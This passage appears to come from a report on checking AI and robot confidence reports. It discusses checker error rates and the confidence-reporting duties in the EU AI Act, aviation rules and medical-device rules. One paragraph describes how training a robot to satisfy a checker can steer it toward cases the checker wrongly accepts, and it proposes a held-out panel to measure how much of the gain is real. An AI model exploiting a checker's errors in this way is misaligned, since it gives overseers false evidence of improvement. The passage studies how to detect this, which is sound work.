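In their survey, Wan and colleagues conclude that more readily available checkers tend to be less credible. This is a judgement about the literature rather than a measured relationship, because they don't place the four kinds of checker on a common numerical scale. Some narrow questions are exceptions. For example, a satellite position is a readily available and credible way to check whether the truck arrived, but it can't show whether the doughnuts are intact. The trade-off is most convincing for tasks where success is hard to define or observe.

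Whatever checks a machine's forecasts needs testing as well. Suppose an image program judges whether deliveries succeeded, and it is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If 95% of deliveries succeed, the program will record a success rate of only 86%. A truck that correctly forecasts 95% will appear overconfident by 9 points, and an engineer who lowers its forecasts to match will make them less accurate.

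Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, along with the number of cases and the kind of material the checker evaluated. In one system they describe, a checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and video generated by a model of the robot's surroundings. The system's developers attributed the gap to flaws in the generated video. An engineer who measured the checker's error rate on recorded video would therefore have the wrong rate for generated video.

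A checker must meet a higher standard when developers train a robot to satisfy it, because training can steer the robot towards cases that the checker wrongly accepts. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the robot before and after training with both the original checker and a panel of others that played no part in the training, then dividing the panel's gain by the original checker's gain. If the original checker's success rate rises from 60% to 90% and the panel's rises from 60% to 70%, the ratio is 10/30, so the panel confirms only a third of the improvement. Nobody has yet built a shared test of this kind for robots. The panel would have to make different mistakes from the original checker, or it would confirm improvements that aren't real.

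### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers that develop high-risk AI systems and on deployers that use them. Three of its articles are the most relevant to confidence reports, and the European Commission publishes the text online.

*Article 13* requires instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's intended purpose, its expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also include information to help deployers interpret the output.

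*Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

*Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, but the article doesn't specify which metrics to use. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

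None of the three articles explicitly requires a confidence figure for each case or a list of the assumptions behind a particular output. A provider could state in the instructions that a system is right 90% of the time and does worse with old data, yet give no information about an individual decision. The duty to disclose foreseeable circumstances covers some assumptions, such as the need for a current map, but only in general terms, so the deployer might not learn that the map in use is nine days old.

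Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret a system's output correctly, and one could argue that some systems need to report confidence case by case to make this possible. The argument is strongest where performance varies widely from case to case. Article 14 also lets people disregard the output "in any particular situation", and average performance is a poor basis for that decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that, under the same article, oversight should address risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data. But Article 14 leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider, and it doesn't require a test of whether operators rely on the system appropriately.

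These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| AI system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
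| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems also covers new units of the same model, so a provider that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development. A buyer who wants a confidence figure for each task and the main assumptions behind it should therefore ask for them in the contract.

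Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to most of the robots and vehicles described so far. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists products that mainly follow their own safety laws, including motor vehicles and uncrewed aircraft. The Commission must write requirements for machinery that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The doughnut truck's obligations would likewise come through vehicle law.

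### Aviation and medical devices

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The proposed specifications are not yet binding. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At level 1, a system assists a person who gathers information or makes decisions. At level 2, it acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. According to Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems*, EASA also distinguishes between explanations for a system's users and explanations for its developers. A pilot may need to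 know why a system recommends a diversion, while an engineer needs to know why it misread a sensor.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 comes closest to calling for case-by-case confidence reports. One of its objectives is for an AI system to indicate how reliable its output is when it explains that output to the user. The paper is guidance and not legally binding. A pilot would also need more than an indication of reliability to see what the system had assumed.

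In June 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to describe a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available. They are not binding and do not require a confidence figure for each patient or a list of the assumptions behind each result. A doctor may therefore learn that a device performs worse on a certain group of patients, but not how reliable its result is for a particular patient.
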